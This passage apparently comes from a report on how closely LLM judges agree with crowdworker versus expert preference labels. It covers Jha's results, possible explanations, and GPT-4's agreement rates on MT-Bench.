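| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers whether or not Jha included the inconsistent items, but the size of the difference is uncertain. With those items included, the differences fell to between 2 and 4 points, and two of the three intervals reached zero.

Jha suggests that the judges may have learned crowdworkers' tastes, because developers often train models on preference data from paid crowdworkers. He could not test this because he did not know what data the models were trained on.

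Another possible explanation is that the expert labels are harder for any judge to match, because the two experts often disagreed and a fixed rule then chose the label. Jha considered label noise as an explanation but dropped it, because it predicts a larger lean for more consistent judges and he found the reverse. Three judges are too few to settle the question. A better test would compare the judges with each pool only on items where both pools were unanimous, since no rule would be needed to choose those labels.

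Agreement on MT-Bench also depends on who votes. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the benchmark's authors 92% of the time and with the recruited voters 85% of the time. The authors may have judged different items, and their figure comes from only 201 comparisons. Still, the seven-point gap between the two groups is larger than the four points by which GPT-4's agreement with humans exceeded humans' agreement with each other.
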